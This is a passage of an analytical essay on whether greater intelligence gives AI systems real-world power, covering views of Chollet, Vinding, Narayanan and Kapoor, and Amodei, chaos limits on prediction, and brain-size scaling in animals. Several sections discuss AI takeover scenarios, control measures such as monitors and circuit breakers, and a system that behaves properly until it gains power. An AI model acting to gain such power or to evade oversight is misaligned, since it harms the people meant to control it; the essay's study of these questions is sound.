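Smith's example of shared knowledge is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small techniques spread across the workforce, and that this is why no rival has managed to steal it. An AI could have trouble acquiring such knowledge for the same reason. But Smith suggests that companies could use smart glasses, gloves and sensors to record everything their workers do, and that an AI could combine the recordings in a way no employee could. If so, shared knowledge would no longer protect people from a capable AI once they gave it the recordings.

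In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom gives a person great influence. But he points out that a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. This is a serious difficulty for Chollet because, if culture is what makes brains powerful, nothing in his argument rules out a large number of machines having a culture too.

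### A step that happened once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one. Unlike chimpanzees, he says, humans have a symbolic language in which they can represent complex concepts. Humans also improve on their ancestors' inventions, while chimpanzees make simple tools but don't build on them. Vinding argues that nobody can repeat this step. Physics, for example, can become more accurate, but no one can again go from having no physics to having some.

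Vinding accepts that humans are born better than other animals at learning language, learning from others and cooperating. But he thinks early humans had roughly the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people today, and had no one to teach them. In his view, most of the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and other animals therefore arose after early humans appeared, over thousands of years of culture. Someone who attributes the whole gap to the brain will expect too much from a sudden improvement in one machine's "brain". Vinding uses this to argue against a sudden takeoff by a single AI, but he says it is no reason for complacency about AI risk.

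Researchers disagree about how much such one-time thresholds explain, but even if this history is right, later differences in power could still be large. Humanity now uses hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, and Vinding counts any further increase as merely quantitative. But a medieval army and a modern one both have language and cumulative technology, and the modern army would win easily. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in his reply to Chollet. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. No new zero-to-one step occurred between 1517 and 2017. The example does support Vinding on where power comes from, because people in 1517 lacked the knowledge rather than the intelligence to understand the design.

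Vinding is more convincing when he denies that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to animals. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and they already know a good deal about minds in general. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that people can use the energy of a star and the speed of light to calculate limits even for a solar system turned into one giant computer. But knowing an opponent's limits isn't the same as knowing what it will do, just as someone can know the rules of chess without being able to predict a grandmaster's moves.

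Vinding himself uses chess to question the popular picture in which all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence, with a vast space above them. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. An early beginner has a rating of around 300, an expert 2,000 to 2,199, and the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Estimates for the best possible chess machine are around 3,600. The human range is thus about 2,580 points, with only about 720 above it. Computers took more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

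This is good evidence that the human range is wide, at least in chess. But the 718-point difference between Carlsen and the perfect machine, though small compared with the human range, is enough that he would lose almost every game. By the formula, he would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games. Chess skill also has a limit, which is perfect play, and we don't know whether engineering or politics has a limit anywhere near the level of the best humans.

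### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about AI's effects should focus on power, by which they mean roughly practical power, rather than intelligence. They doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on one scale across species. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are, in that sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

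Capability and power can come apart. An AI that knows exactly how to empty a bank account has no power over the account unless it can get access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear about superintelligence as a chain with two steps:

greater capability → greater power → loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. That leaves two ways to prevent a catastrophe. People can keep even very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause one, or they can align the systems so that they won't use their power against people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on the first approach and concentrate on alignment, because they expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever anyone does. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first approach.

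One of their reasons is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email might be for marketing or for stealing passwords. Filters that scan incoming mail and browsers that block malicious sites work in either case, and would also work against an AI that pursued bad goals of its own. Engineers can limit a capable system in many other ways, such as giving it access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, having simpler and more reliable programs monitor it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

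Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to withhold power from systems that haven't earned it. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let a similar system run a factory. This argument works well against machines that follow instructions too literally, but less well against a system that behaves properly until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that second case as an engineering problem that better testing and AI-assisted detection can address.

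A larger gap is that their essay explicitly excludes military AI. That is reasonable in an essay about ordinary technology, but a state that fears losing a war has unusually strong reasons to give a capable system power, and a decisive strategic advantage is partly a military idea. The AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and militaries. It also argues that ordinary computer security assumes that enemies have limited resources and that friends can be trusted. An intelligence agency facing a rival agency can't assume either, so it also checks the loyalty of its own staff, which is the equivalent of alignment. How well this comparison holds depends on how much more capable the AI is than the people and programs guarding it.

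Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis later in 2025, in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The words "should be" make the thesis partly advice, since people could fail to impose those limits. They also acknowledged that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

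Narayanan and Kapoor went further in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with people who had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both groups defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade. The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction already looks wrong, since Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. The disproof is evidence of the model's capability, but it required no control over anything outside a computer, so it is little evidence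 about the first step in the chain.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on jobs would be slow, but was much more worried about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor responded the same month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, by separating two arguments that readers had often treated as one. AI changes the economy slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise their work, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for this. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

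Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. Such programs have outperformed unaided people for years and are freely available, but they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites early on, and they expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They still prefer strengthening defences to restricting models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

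This makes their position more defensible but narrower. An AI that worked against its operators would be much like an attacker, since it wouldn't need companies to reorganise around it. Slow adoption would then offer little protection, and keeping the AI from power would depend on defenders who could match it.

### Whether people with AI can keep pace

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that defenders can. They think AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI, except in tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess, where a person can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. They argue that few real tasks are like this, and that when one is, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. They expect AI to far outperform people in few other tasks, and propose forecasting and persuasion as tests of this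 prediction.

In the 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer oliviahelens objects that the comparison between AI and people who use AI is true by construction. Any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement for its users, so AI can never surpass them. The AI Futures Project makes the same point with a joke borrowed from a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a human, since a person standing on a train is, in some sense, larger than the train.

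This objection succeeds. If a person can always follow the AI's advice, and waiting for the person does no harm, the pair will do at least as well as the AI alone, even if the person contributes nothing. oliviahelens gives chess as an example. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov argued for two decades that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person had stopped being useful. When all of a pair's ability comes from the AI, whether the person still has any power depends on whether the AI does what the person wants.

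The argument is therefore partly circular. Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI is much more tractable if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. But AI assistance only adds to people's capabilities if they can already control the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this circularity by having people use many separate systems, with simpler, more trustworthy ones checking the stronger ones, so that people needn't trust any one system completely. This seems promising while the systems are close in ability, but less so as the gap grows.

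The same critique disputes that speed is the main human limitation. People's accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40%, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and slow reflexes don't explain the gap. This is a good counterexample to the claim about capability, but it also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power well, because the biologists who used AlphaFold's predictions gained power from them and AlphaFold itself gained none.

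The critic also asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that intelligent people invented every tool and still say that it took a great many of them, building on one another's work. This reply only shifts the burden of proof. The two sides still disagree about how much of that work a more capable machine could skip.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also object to comparing AI with an individual's intelligence. But if groups are the right unit of comparison for humans, they may be the right unit for machines too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), agrees that power comes less from brilliant scheming than from the authority and trust that make other people cooperate. But he expects automated companies to outcompete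 everyone else by ordinary commercial means. Their workers could start with much of what humanity has written down. They could also copy what they learned instead of teaching it again to every new generation, as Yudkowsky observes of machines in general.

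## The view that thinking is one input among several

People who hold the third view argue that results depend on several inputs, and that more of one input brings little once another runs short. An automated company that made medicines, for example, could copy its knowledge in moments but would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. People who hold this view expect such waits to determine much of what a superintelligence can achieve. They can still accept that machines will think far better than people and could have a culture of their own.

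Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes this idea from economics in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its marginal return. If an air force has 100 single-seat planes and 60 pilots, hiring 40 more pilots lets it fly 40 more planes, but hiring another 40 after that adds nothing. Amodei wants people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and to ask of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The marginal return to intelligence is close to the practical return on cognitive ability, but it varies from task to task and tends to fall as intelligence rises.

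The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and run as millions of copies, each able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't believe it would transform the world within days, because even geniuses have to build hardware and run experiments. But he finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

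Amodei's first limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. A cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum development time, however intelligent its developers. Missing data is another limit. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, are also too complex to predict far ahead.

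Human constraints include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. Finally, physics limits how fast signals can travel and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Of the limits Amodei lists, only the physical laws are absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for example by developing cell-culture experiments to replace those on live animals. The human constraints also depend on who is acting. He assumes an AI that doesn't want to break the law or harm people, and says an AI without those scruples belongs in a discussion of risks. The constraints he lists would therefore restrict a law-abiding scientist more than they would restrict a system trying to seize power, although people would try to stop such a system.

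### A project that is mostly thinking

Suppose that a project takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.9 years, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about five times as fast. In general, if thinking makes up a share f of the project and becomes s times as fast,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

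Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9, the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

| Speed of thinking | Time for the project | Total speed-up | Gain from a further 1% in thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 years | 1× | 0.90% |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 5.3× | 0.47% |
| 100× | 1.09 years | 9.2× | 0.08% |
| 1,000× | 1.01 years | 9.9× | 0.01% |

If we use speed as a measure of intelligence, the last column is the marginal return to intelligence. It falls by a factor of about a hundred across the table, though faster thought always helps the project.

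Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the same effect within the company. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and people's capacity to review it became a new bottleneck. Chollet also expected such bottlenecks but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from them than Amodei does.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. Under the formula, a single project with thinking 100 times as fast speeds up tenfold only if waiting makes up no more than about 9% of the work. That seems optimistic for biology. But Amodei's prediction doesn't require every project to speed up tenfold, because many could run at once. The formula limits how soon one project can finish, but a hundred independent projects that each take a year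 could still produce a hundred discoveries in that year.

This also explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though both would mean a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. If a round of experiments takes a year, researchers can run ten rounds in ten years but only one in a single year, which gives them no chance to learn from mistakes.

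His evidence for high returns to intelligence in biology comes from the history of its major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

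The CRISPR case is good evidence that some discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because a list of successes leaves out the clever ideas that failed for lack of data. Running hundreds of projects at once would also take hundreds of times the laboratory space, equipment and animals, so one of these inputs could run short.

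### Forecasts that run out

More intelligence would help especially little in predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. Their standard example is the weather, which simulations predict fairly well for a few days. After about ten days, the simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

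If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, an initial error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the forecast error doubles every two days, for example, a starting measurement a thousand times better adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, of useful forecast. Making the measurement another thousand times better adds only another 20 days. Heninger and Johnson call such returns logarithmic. Greater intelligence doesn't supply the better measurement by itself, since somebody has to build and install the instruments. Quantum uncertainty also rules out perfect precision.

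Heninger (2023) analyses pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. (Five to the twelfth power is about 244 million, which turns a tenth of a nanometre into roughly 2.4 centimetres.) Aiming a thousand times more precisely would therefore make only about four more bounces predictable.

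Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict exactly what it will do, and that a superintelligence might be better at this. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

The human brain may also be partly chaotic. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson regard it as unsettled whether this matters for the whole brain. If it does, people would be harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events that no human could follow. Chaos is a strong objection to that plan because the uncertainty would grow at every step. It protects people much less against ordinary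 persuasion, because the persuader hears each reply and can adjust.

### Changing the task

Both calculations assume the task stays the same, but a capable agent could change it. In the ten-year project, it could replace slow experiments with simulations. If simulations replaced 80% of the experimental work, the unavoidable wait would fall from a year to about ten weeks, and the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. With thinking and simulation both 100 times as fast, the project would run about 34 times as fast, compared with 9.2 times without the simulations.

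Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), expects AI simulation or analysis to replace many slow steps in testing drugs. Models might predict whether a drug is toxic, for example, so that companies no longer had to test it on several animal species. Regulators would have to accept the new methods before these could shorten the American or European regulatory process, which now typically takes seven to eight years. But that time already varies a great deal. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that drugs with large effects need smaller trials.

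Simulation is limited because someone has to check its results against the real world. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". A simulation might predict the long-term effects, but nobody would know how far to trust it if the drug were unlike anything tested before.

An agent could also choose projects that involve little waiting. If thinking makes up 99% of a project, faster thinking can speed the project up by at most a hundredfold. The talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that abundant machine thinking could speed up some improvements to AI even without a massive increase in computing power for experiments. Machines can also sometimes take over the step that delays a project and do it faster. Anthropic now has its model Claude review proposed code, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of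 the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That seems right, but it is no reason to expect a machine to get around all of them, or to do so quickly. Amodei already accepts that intelligence will eventually find ways around most limits, so he and the commenter disagree mainly about how long that would take.

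Forecasting a chaotic system is different because simulation fails. The best reply there is that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, gives the example of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which can swing chaotically but stays upright if vibrated fast enough. Control can also work through repeated correction. If the error doubles every two days and a controller corrects the system daily, the error grows by only about 41% between corrections. The controller then needs only a one-day forecast, and extending it by 20 days wouldn't help.

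This works only if the controller can push the system hard enough, and nobody can yet do that to a storm. Another option is to rely less on forecasts, as a farmer who can't predict a drought can still build a reservoir. Heninger similarly notes that pinball players often improve by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, and a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that control usually works this way. Under the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Measurements a thousand times better would still add only about 20 days of useful forecast, but this would limit only plans that depended on predicting the system far ahead.

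The forum post also objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since chaos limits human planning too and humans still achieve a great deal. This objection refutes the inference from chaos that a superintelligence would be impossible or ineffective, but Heninger and Johnson don't make that inference. They say there are undoubtedly many tasks on which performance far above the human level is possible. The important question is how much predictable structure humans have yet to find, and neither side has a way to measure it.

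### A limited lead can still be enough

In his 2026 essays, Amodei puts much more weight on power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. He thinks it would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He considers the AI's lack of a body the best counterargument, but replies that it could take control of existing robots or build new ones, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power". He suggests that a country whose AI was three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

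This is all consistent with the idea of limiting factors, and the January essay repeats that the response time of the physical world may hold the machines back. Even if the speed-up were limited to tenfold, it would be a very large advantage over someone who had none. If one country's AI research ran ten times as fast as another's, it would open a three-year lead in four months. Whether that lead would be enough for dominance is a separate question, and the comparison with swordsmen illustrates Amodei's belief but is not evidence for it.

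Limiting factors matter more when both sides have capable AI. In the ten-year project, a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person finishes only about 8% faster than one that thinks 100 times as fast. Both finish far sooner than unaided people would, but they face the same wait, so they finish at almost the same time. In the weather example, a country with measurements a thousand times better than its rival's could forecast storms 20 days further ahead. This would help it plan a naval attack, but would rarely decide a war by itself.

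The limits may also constrain one side of a contest more than the other. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use in a defensive programme, and that the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Attackers don't have to repair anything, so faster thinking could help them more than defenders, even if both sides had the same AI.

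Amodei's view of AI research has also changed in emphasis. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because other inputs would limit what the smarter systems could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He still expects curing most major diseases to take 5 to 10 years. Limiting factors could explain the difference, since much of AI research happens on computers, while medicine has to wait for results in cells and patients.

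In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes adding legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In the formula, a compulsory wait would cap the speed-up however fast the systems became at research. It would slow only the developers who obeyed it, so its effect on the balance of power would depend on whether governments could enforce it on all the leading developers.

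## Does a large body use up a large brain?

The three views differ partly over facts, starting with facts about animal brains. If bigger brains always brought more intelligence, sperm whales and elephants would be the most intelligent mammals, and their lack of power would be good evidence that intelligence achieves little by itself. The usual reply is that an elephant uses most of its brain to run its body. If so, more brain can still mean more intelligence, once we allow for what the body needs.

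The psychologist Harry Jerison turned this idea into the encephalization quotient, which he developed in the late 1960s and presented in his book *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973). He assumed, as *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* explains, that a given mass of body requires a corresponding mass of brain for routine work such as controlling temperature. Brain tissue beyond that amount would add capacity for "information-processing". Jerison estimated the expected brain mass from the general trend among mammals:

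EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

For a human of 65 kg, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 g, so a brain of 1,350 g gives an EQ of about 7. For an elephant of 5,000 kg, the expected mass is about 3,510 g, so a brain of 4,600 g gives an EQ of about 1.3. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, that is similar to the EQ of a walrus, a camel or a squirrel.

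An animal's EQ depends on which group it is compared with. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) gives humans an EQ of seven compared with other mammals but only three compared with other primates. EQ also depends on which individual is measured. An elephant with a 4,927 g brain and a 3,185 kg body, the figures in the earlier comparison of six mammals, scores 1.9. If the 65 kg human gained 50% in weight, their EQ would fall from 7 to 5.3 with no loss of intelligence.

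### The exponent

The exponent of 2/3 comes from geometry. An animal twice as long, wide and tall as another has four times the surface and eight times the mass, and 8^(2/3) is 4. The exponent therefore makes sense if the brain's work grows with the body's surface. Some biologists prefer 3/4, which they derive from how much energy the brain uses.

Using an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3 has a large effect on the results for heavy animals. If we keep the expected brain of a 1 kg animal at 12 g, as in Jerison's formula, and change only the exponent, the human EQ falls from 7 to 4.9. The elephant's falls from 1.3 to 0.64, which means its brain is smaller than expected for its body rather than larger.

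Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) argue in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* that neither exponent is right, because the relation isn't a power law. A power law is a straight line when both masses are plotted on logarithmic scales, but a curve fit their data on 1,504 mammal species better, even when each order of mammals had its own line. On these scales, brain mass rises less steeply as bodies get heavier. This would explain why earlier researchers found different exponents in different groups, since the groups also differ in typical body size.

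The same team extended the analysis to 4,679 animal species, including birds, fish and insects. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, fitted

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) − 0.014 × (log(body mass))².

The exponent at any given size is the slope of this curve, which falls by 0.028 for every tenfold increase in body mass. It is therefore about 0.14 lower for an elephant than for a mouse. Their example is the sperm whale, whose brain weighs about 7.8 kg in their data. A straight line predicts about 12 kg and the curve about 7 kg, so the whale has 35% less brain than expected on the first and 11% more on the second. An EQ based on a straight line will tend to underrate large animals for this reason alone. (Elephants are a partial exception. They and the manatees and dugongs depart from the common curve, and Baker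 and colleagues don't know why.)

Baker and colleagues trace the curve to differences within species. Heavier members of a species tend to have larger brains, but this tendency is weaker in species with larger bodies. When the researchers allowed for this, the curve across species disappeared. They don't yet know what causes the pattern within species. Venditti and colleagues had already found that neither the energy budgets of large animals nor the way their brains are connected explained the curve.

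Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, makes two objections to EQ and considers each fatal. The first is that no single exponent holds for all mammals, so no mammal has an "expected" brain size. The single curve largely answers this, because it gives an expected size for every species, though not the size Jerison used. The second, which a better curve doesn't answer, is that mammal brains aren't larger and smaller versions of one design. For the same size of medulla, the part of the brain next to the spinal cord, monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex in mammals) as carnivores do.

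### An average is not a requirement

Even a perfect curve would show only how much brain animals of a given weight typically have, while Jerison's hypothesis is about how much they need to run their bodies. That amount must be below the average, because many species have less brain than average and their bodies work well. A mouse with a 0.5 g brain and a 35 g body has an EQ of 0.39. If the requirement also rises with body mass to the power 2/3, running a body can take at most 39% of the expected brain mass, and less if the mouse uses some of its brain for thinking.

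The hypothesis is about the surplus left after subtracting the body's requirement from brain size, whereas EQ divides brain size by that requirement. If we subtract instead of dividing, humans lose most of their lead.

| Brain needed for the body, as a share of the expected mass | Human surplus | Elephant surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,160 g | 1,090 g |
| 70% | 1,210 g | 2,140 g |
| 39% (the most a mouse could need) | 1,270 g | 3,230 g |

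Even in the first row, which is the least favourable to the elephant, the elephant and the human have nearly equal amounts of spare brain. In the last row, the elephant has about two and a half times as much as the human. If elephants are less intelligent than humans, body maintenance alone would not explain it. Spare tissue might do less in an elephant, or the same gain in intelligence might take more tissue in a larger brain.

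The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the amount of brain a body needs grows as the 2/3 power of body mass. If an elephant's body needs much more brain than scaling up from a mouse would predict, the elephant's surplus is smaller.

### What a larger body demands

It isn't obvious that basic tasks take more brain in a larger organism. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* quotes a typical list of the tasks said to need it: controlling temperature, breathing and moving. But an elephant's brain has to produce only a slow rhythm for breathing, even though its lungs are enormous.

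Movement is similar. *Are big brains for processing sensory input?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that nerves signal muscles rather than power them. The brain makes a muscle contract harder by sending impulses more often, not by sending stronger ones. A larger muscle may need more nerve cells to reach all its fibres, but for the limbs those cells are in the spinal cord. An elephant also has no more limbs to coordinate than a mouse, and their limbs have much the same joints. The post makes a similar point about blue whales, which have huge brains and hardly any limbs.

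One commenter suggests that size could still make movement harder. If signals take longer to cross a large brain and body, a badly placed leg will go uncorrected for longer and the animal might fall, so it would need to predict its own movements better. This is plausible, but the commenter didn't know whether elephant brains are slow.

The post's own explanation is that a larger animal can collect more sensory information and support the brain tissue needed to process it. The author notes that African elephants have the strongest sense of smell known in any species, and that humans beat mice in a test of sensitivity to odours, though another commenter wonders whether humans chose the odours. The author originally counted the elephant's large cerebellum as further evidence, believing that it handles smell, but later acknowledged having misread "cerebrum" as "cerebellum".

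Skin area gives a rough idea of how much sensory input could grow with body size. If an elephant and a mouse had the same shape, the elephant would have about 2,700 times as much skin and, with equally dense touch receptors, 2,700 times as many signals to process. The surplus figures in the table already account for this increase, because they use the same 2/3 power of body mass. The estimate is also probably too high, since an error of a few centimetres in locating a touch matters much less to an elephant than to a mouse. Sensory input could use up the elephant's surplus only if the elephant sensed the world in much finer detail than a mouse does.

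Commenters ask whether blind people should then be more intelligent, since they have less sensory input to process. As far as they know, blind people often have better hearing and working memory but not higher IQs. The author replies that the other senses probably take over the brain's visual areas. One commenter thinks a species that had evolved without sight would be a better comparison. The author expects that such a species' other senses would also improve, and that it would become more intelligent only if its EQ stayed the same while less of its cortex processed sensory input. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the hypothesis hard to test. Measuring the sensory regions of a blue whale's brain, as one commenter proposes, would be a better first test.

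Another commenter proposes that large animals have large brains because natural selection has done less to make their brains compact. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but an elephant's brain is only about 0.15% of its body, so a less efficient brain adds relatively little to the energy it needs. If so, the extra tissue would serve neither the body nor thought.

Body plan may matter more than weight. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, which can bend at any point and carry suckers that both touch and taste. This suggests that controlling a body can take up most of a nervous system. A formula based on body mass would miss this, because an octopus is much lighter than a person, and so would a formula that counted only the brain. Vertebrates also have some of the neural circuits for movement outside the brain. Willemet notes that in mammals the spinal cord grows with the body.

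The elephant's equivalent of an octopus arm is its trunk, which can pluck a single leaf or lift a heavy load. A commenter on the LessWrong post relays the suggestion that the trunk is why elephants have such a large cerebellum, which holds nearly all their neurons. If that is right, an elephant's body does use an unusual amount of its nervous system, but because of the trunk rather than its weight. The explanation wouldn't apply to whales, which are heavier and have no trunk.

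### Tissue that does both

The trunk explanation relies on a long-held but outdated view that the cerebellum is for movement. Magielse and colleagues review evidence that the human cerebellum also contributes to working memory, decision making, emotion and understanding other people's minds. Early studies of patients with damage to the cerebellum had already found changes in their thinking. The human cerebellum takes up about 10% of the brain's volume and holds about 80% of its neurons.

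The wiring helps to explain this. The cerebellum and the cerebral cortex are connected in loops. Researchers who traced these loops in capuchin monkeys found that those for movement and those for other functions run through different parts of the same relay station. In humans, the cerebellum is linked to areas at the front of the cortex that are important for planning. The same kind of circuit could make both skilled movements and familiar steps in reasoning automatic, which would free the cortex for other work.

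So we can't simply subtract the whole cerebellum as tissue that runs the body, or count all of it as thinking tissue. In principle, researchers could divide it by its connections, but the split would probably differ between species. The cerebellum makes up 14% of the brain in orcas and 7% in sperm whales, and Magielse and colleagues suggest that ecology and cognitive ability may both contribute to the difference.

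In *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026), Song, Heldstab and colleagues tried to separate the brain's work statistically into four parts: regulating the body (somatic functions), processing sensory input, controlling movement, and cognition. They used body size as the measure of the somatic part and tested how well brain size predicted each part across primates. Brain size predicted the somatic part most strongly and the other three somewhat less, and about equally. Primates with larger brains therefore tend to have sharper senses, more complex movement and better cognition, and all three seem to have evolved together.

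Their results also suggest that brain and body size are correlated both because larger bodies require more brain and because the two tend to evolve together. Song and colleagues say it is currently impossible to estimate how much each contributes. So nobody can give a reliable figure for the share of a brain that serves the body, even in primates, which biologists have studied more closely than elephants or whales.

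### Tests of relative and absolute size

We can avoid that problem by asking which brain measure best predicts how animals perform in tests. If large bodies use up large brains, relative measures such as EQ should predict performance better than absolute brain size does.

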